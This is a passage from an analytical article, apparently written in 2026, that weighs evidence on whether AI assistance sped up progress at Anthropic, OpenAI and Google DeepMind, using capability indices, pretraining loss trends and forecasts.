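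Unreleased models can also make steady progress look like a jump. Between September and November, Anthropic's best internal score rose by 4.5 points. If the company released its November model next, the public would see a one-day rise of 6.9 points over Fable 5.2, equal to more than five months of progress at the old rate.

### A late turn to reasoning

Anthropic may instead have sped up because it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or more after OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models produced that acceleration and that Anthropic's showed none at the time. Anthropic's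 own doubling came in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still poor in 2024.

OpenAI's scores fit this account. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 127 and o3 (April 2025) scored 149, a gain of 24 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 176.4 in November 2026, a gain of 17 points a year since o3. Progress in OpenAI's released models sped up once, around the switch to reasoning, and did not speed up again, even though the company's researchers went from modest to heavy use of agents during 2026. If AI's help doubled the pace at Anthropic, it ought to have visibly sped up progress at OpenAI too.

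Anthropic's record may look more dramatic than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, and has no scores for OpenAI's unreleased models. Anthropic's record would look much less dramatic if it also stopped at the released models. The late-reasoning account predicts a new, constant slope after 2025, but progress across the unreleased Claude models still seems to be accelerating. METR thinks other factors played a large part in the start of the acceleration, however, so the dispute is mainly over the second half of 2026, for which only a few scores are public.

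Epoch AI's 2024 data also include an exception, an index that showed no acceleration. It was built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve with only five attempts at each and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not been training for such conditions. Acceleration can therefore be large on tasks that companies train for and absent on others.

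Pooling the companies' data can also create a misleading acceleration. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total. Similarly, the best score in the industry can start rising faster because a company that is improving faster has taken the lead.

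### Seven times faster at predicting text

OpenAI's pretraining record contains a much larger break. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, known as a token. Its loss is the average surprise at what actually comes next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions.

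On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these losses. On that line, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The loss was 0.902 for o3's base model, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released by November. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 41% for o3's base model to 48% for the unreleased model.

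Nine months of progress at the new rate amounts to 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By the formula for jumps, OpenAI is about four and a half years ahead of its old trend, a jump in the same range as the one in image recognition in 2012.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation in which AI contributes little. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once OpenAI fixed its pretraining, it could apply two years of accumulated improvements and then use computing power it already had for several larger runs. gw presents this as the default hypothesis.

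If gw is right, this is a catch-up jump in the strict sense. OpenAI was working as hard as it could on AI, but pretraining had fallen behind while attention went to reasoning models. OpenAI cannot have neglected pretraining the way programmers neglected Go, though, because it had been trying to improve it, and the hidden gain built up because those attempts failed.

The delay also makes the break look larger than it was. If half of the four years before the break brought almost no progress, the rate in the other half was about double the average, and the acceleration shrinks from sevenfold to three- or fourfold. But a delay that ended in March does not obviously explain why loss was still falling fast in November. Larger runs may be the reason, as gw suggests, or AI may have begun to help, as OpenAI's researchers said of Codex and GPT-6.2 Astra, though nobody has quantified that help.

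Anthropic's loss shows a smaller change. According to 机器之心, it fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, reached 0.237. The unreleased November model reached 0.225, so loss fell about twice as fast after April as before. Here too, the clearest evidence of an acceleration after Mythos comes from a model that nobody outside the company can use. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so each company's rate can be compared only with its own earlier rates.

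### Why the index barely moved

Despite the sevenfold change in loss, OpenAI's models did not accelerate nearly as much on the Epoch index. Kaplan's figures show that the two measures are only loosely connected. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, and the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A company can therefore gain years of progress in pretraining even though most of what users notice depends on another part of the work.

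Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a further explanation from METR, which proposed in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Some may gain much more than others from a long stretch of written reasoning, which could explain why the loss breaks from its trend while the Epoch index and another capability index, MCI, do not. METR calls the idea a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

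The case resembles the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues described, in which one process becomes far more efficient but the others limit the overall gain. It suggests that a catch-up in one part of AI research could be large and sudden and still raise the overall pace only a little. Bottlenecks might therefore absorb much of a jump, as some expect, but they would absorb less if the delayed part were the one holding everything else back.

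### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

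A steady rate of progress at a company that already uses AI for most of its code is evidence that heavy use doesn't necessarily speed up progress. But AI could still matter a great deal there, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and the company might need growing help from AI just to maintain its pace.

Seven weeks later, however, one of the laboratory's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors. His interview, published on 29 November, does not strictly contradict the October report, because recursive self-improvement could be a major factor in the gains without making them arrive faster than before, and the interview came after newer models. But the October report's measurements deserve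 more weight than his description until Google publishes new ones.

### The sizes compared

At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic made in one year the progress that would previously have taken 1.9 years, which put it 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. The other records can also be expressed as years ahead of trend.

| Record | Change | Years ahead of the old trend | Part that AI played |
|---|---|---|---|
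| Go, 2015 to 2017 | Jump | about 10 | |
| Image recognition, 2011 to 2012 | Jump, then acceleration | 3 to 6 | |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, February to November 2026 | Acceleration, possibly a delayed catch-up | about 4.5, or about 2 after allowing for the delay | Unknown |
| Anthropic's index, October 2025 to October 2026 | Acceleration | 0.9, or 0.1 to 1.9 under other analysis choices | Perhaps 80% by the end |
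| Claude Mythos Preview alone, April 2026 | Jump | 0.4 | Little, according to Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's index, to October 2026 | Neither | about 0 | None visible in the pace |

At its present pace, Anthropic would need eleven years to get as far ahead of its old trend as computer Go did in two. Nobody expects the pace to stay the same for that long, but the comparison does mean that the companies' overall indices contain no jump as large as the one in Go. The only record that comes close to the older cases measures a single component of a model's ability.

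However, measuring a lead in years of progress doesn't show how much each year matters. Ten years of progress in Go, at one stone a year, affected only the results of a board game. A year of progress in general-purpose models now affects many more tasks, so a lead of 0.9 years may matter more than it seems.

### Forecasters who did not expect it

Many people who follow AI closely expected less than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased it toward finding a doubling.

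In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's findings to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The project now estimates that progress is five months ahead of its own *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought too fast.

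Anthropic also overestimated the productivity gain it would need to double overall progress. In April, its staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger, or around fortyfold. By October, staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold, and METR judged that progress had already doubled. Staff polls are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, bottlenecks have limited the benefit of the extra labour much less than Anthropic expected.

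Mowshowitz was not surprised, and found it odd that others were. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had been warning for months. The timing of the news also made the change look more sudden than it was, since a forecaster who had read Anthropic's private report in August would have found little new in METR's November estimate.

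The forecasting errors are modest when measured in years of progress. Over a full year, Greenblatt's range would have put AI 0.15 to 0.3 years ahead of the old trend, while progress at 1.7 times the old pace would put it 0.7 years ahead, a difference of five to seven months. However, AI's contribution seems to have grown quickly. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their model on the assumption that AI had raised the pace to 1.2 times the old level in May and 1.7 times in November, which would mean that the amount AI added to the pace more than tripled in six months. They also conclude that each extra point on the Epoch index must recently have raised research productivity by a larger factor than before, as Cunningham and colleagues had suspected.

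Christiano's argument is about how much effort developers make, not how well outsiders can forecast, so surprise does not refute it. Anthropic kept applying its newest models to research, and its unreleased models improved in steps of four to six points, each equal to a few months of progress at the old rate. This is what the retesting argument predicts. But many people had also taken the argument as reassurance that they would see a large change coming in such a heavily watched field. Most of them misjudged the pace of 2026, and they learned of it from a report whose key evidence they could not read.

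OpenAI's pretraining is harder for Christiano to explain. OpenAI had as much reason as any company to keep that work up to date, yet several years' worth of measured improvement may have been missing for two years and then arrived within months. If so, attention to AI research as a whole did not guarantee results in each part of it.

Companies may also start to delay training or using new models on purpose. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He has also proposed that a company wait some days before using a newly trained model for research on AI capabilities. Waiting a few days would leave almost no gain unused, but waiting many months would create the gap that Christiano thought could end in a sudden takeoff.
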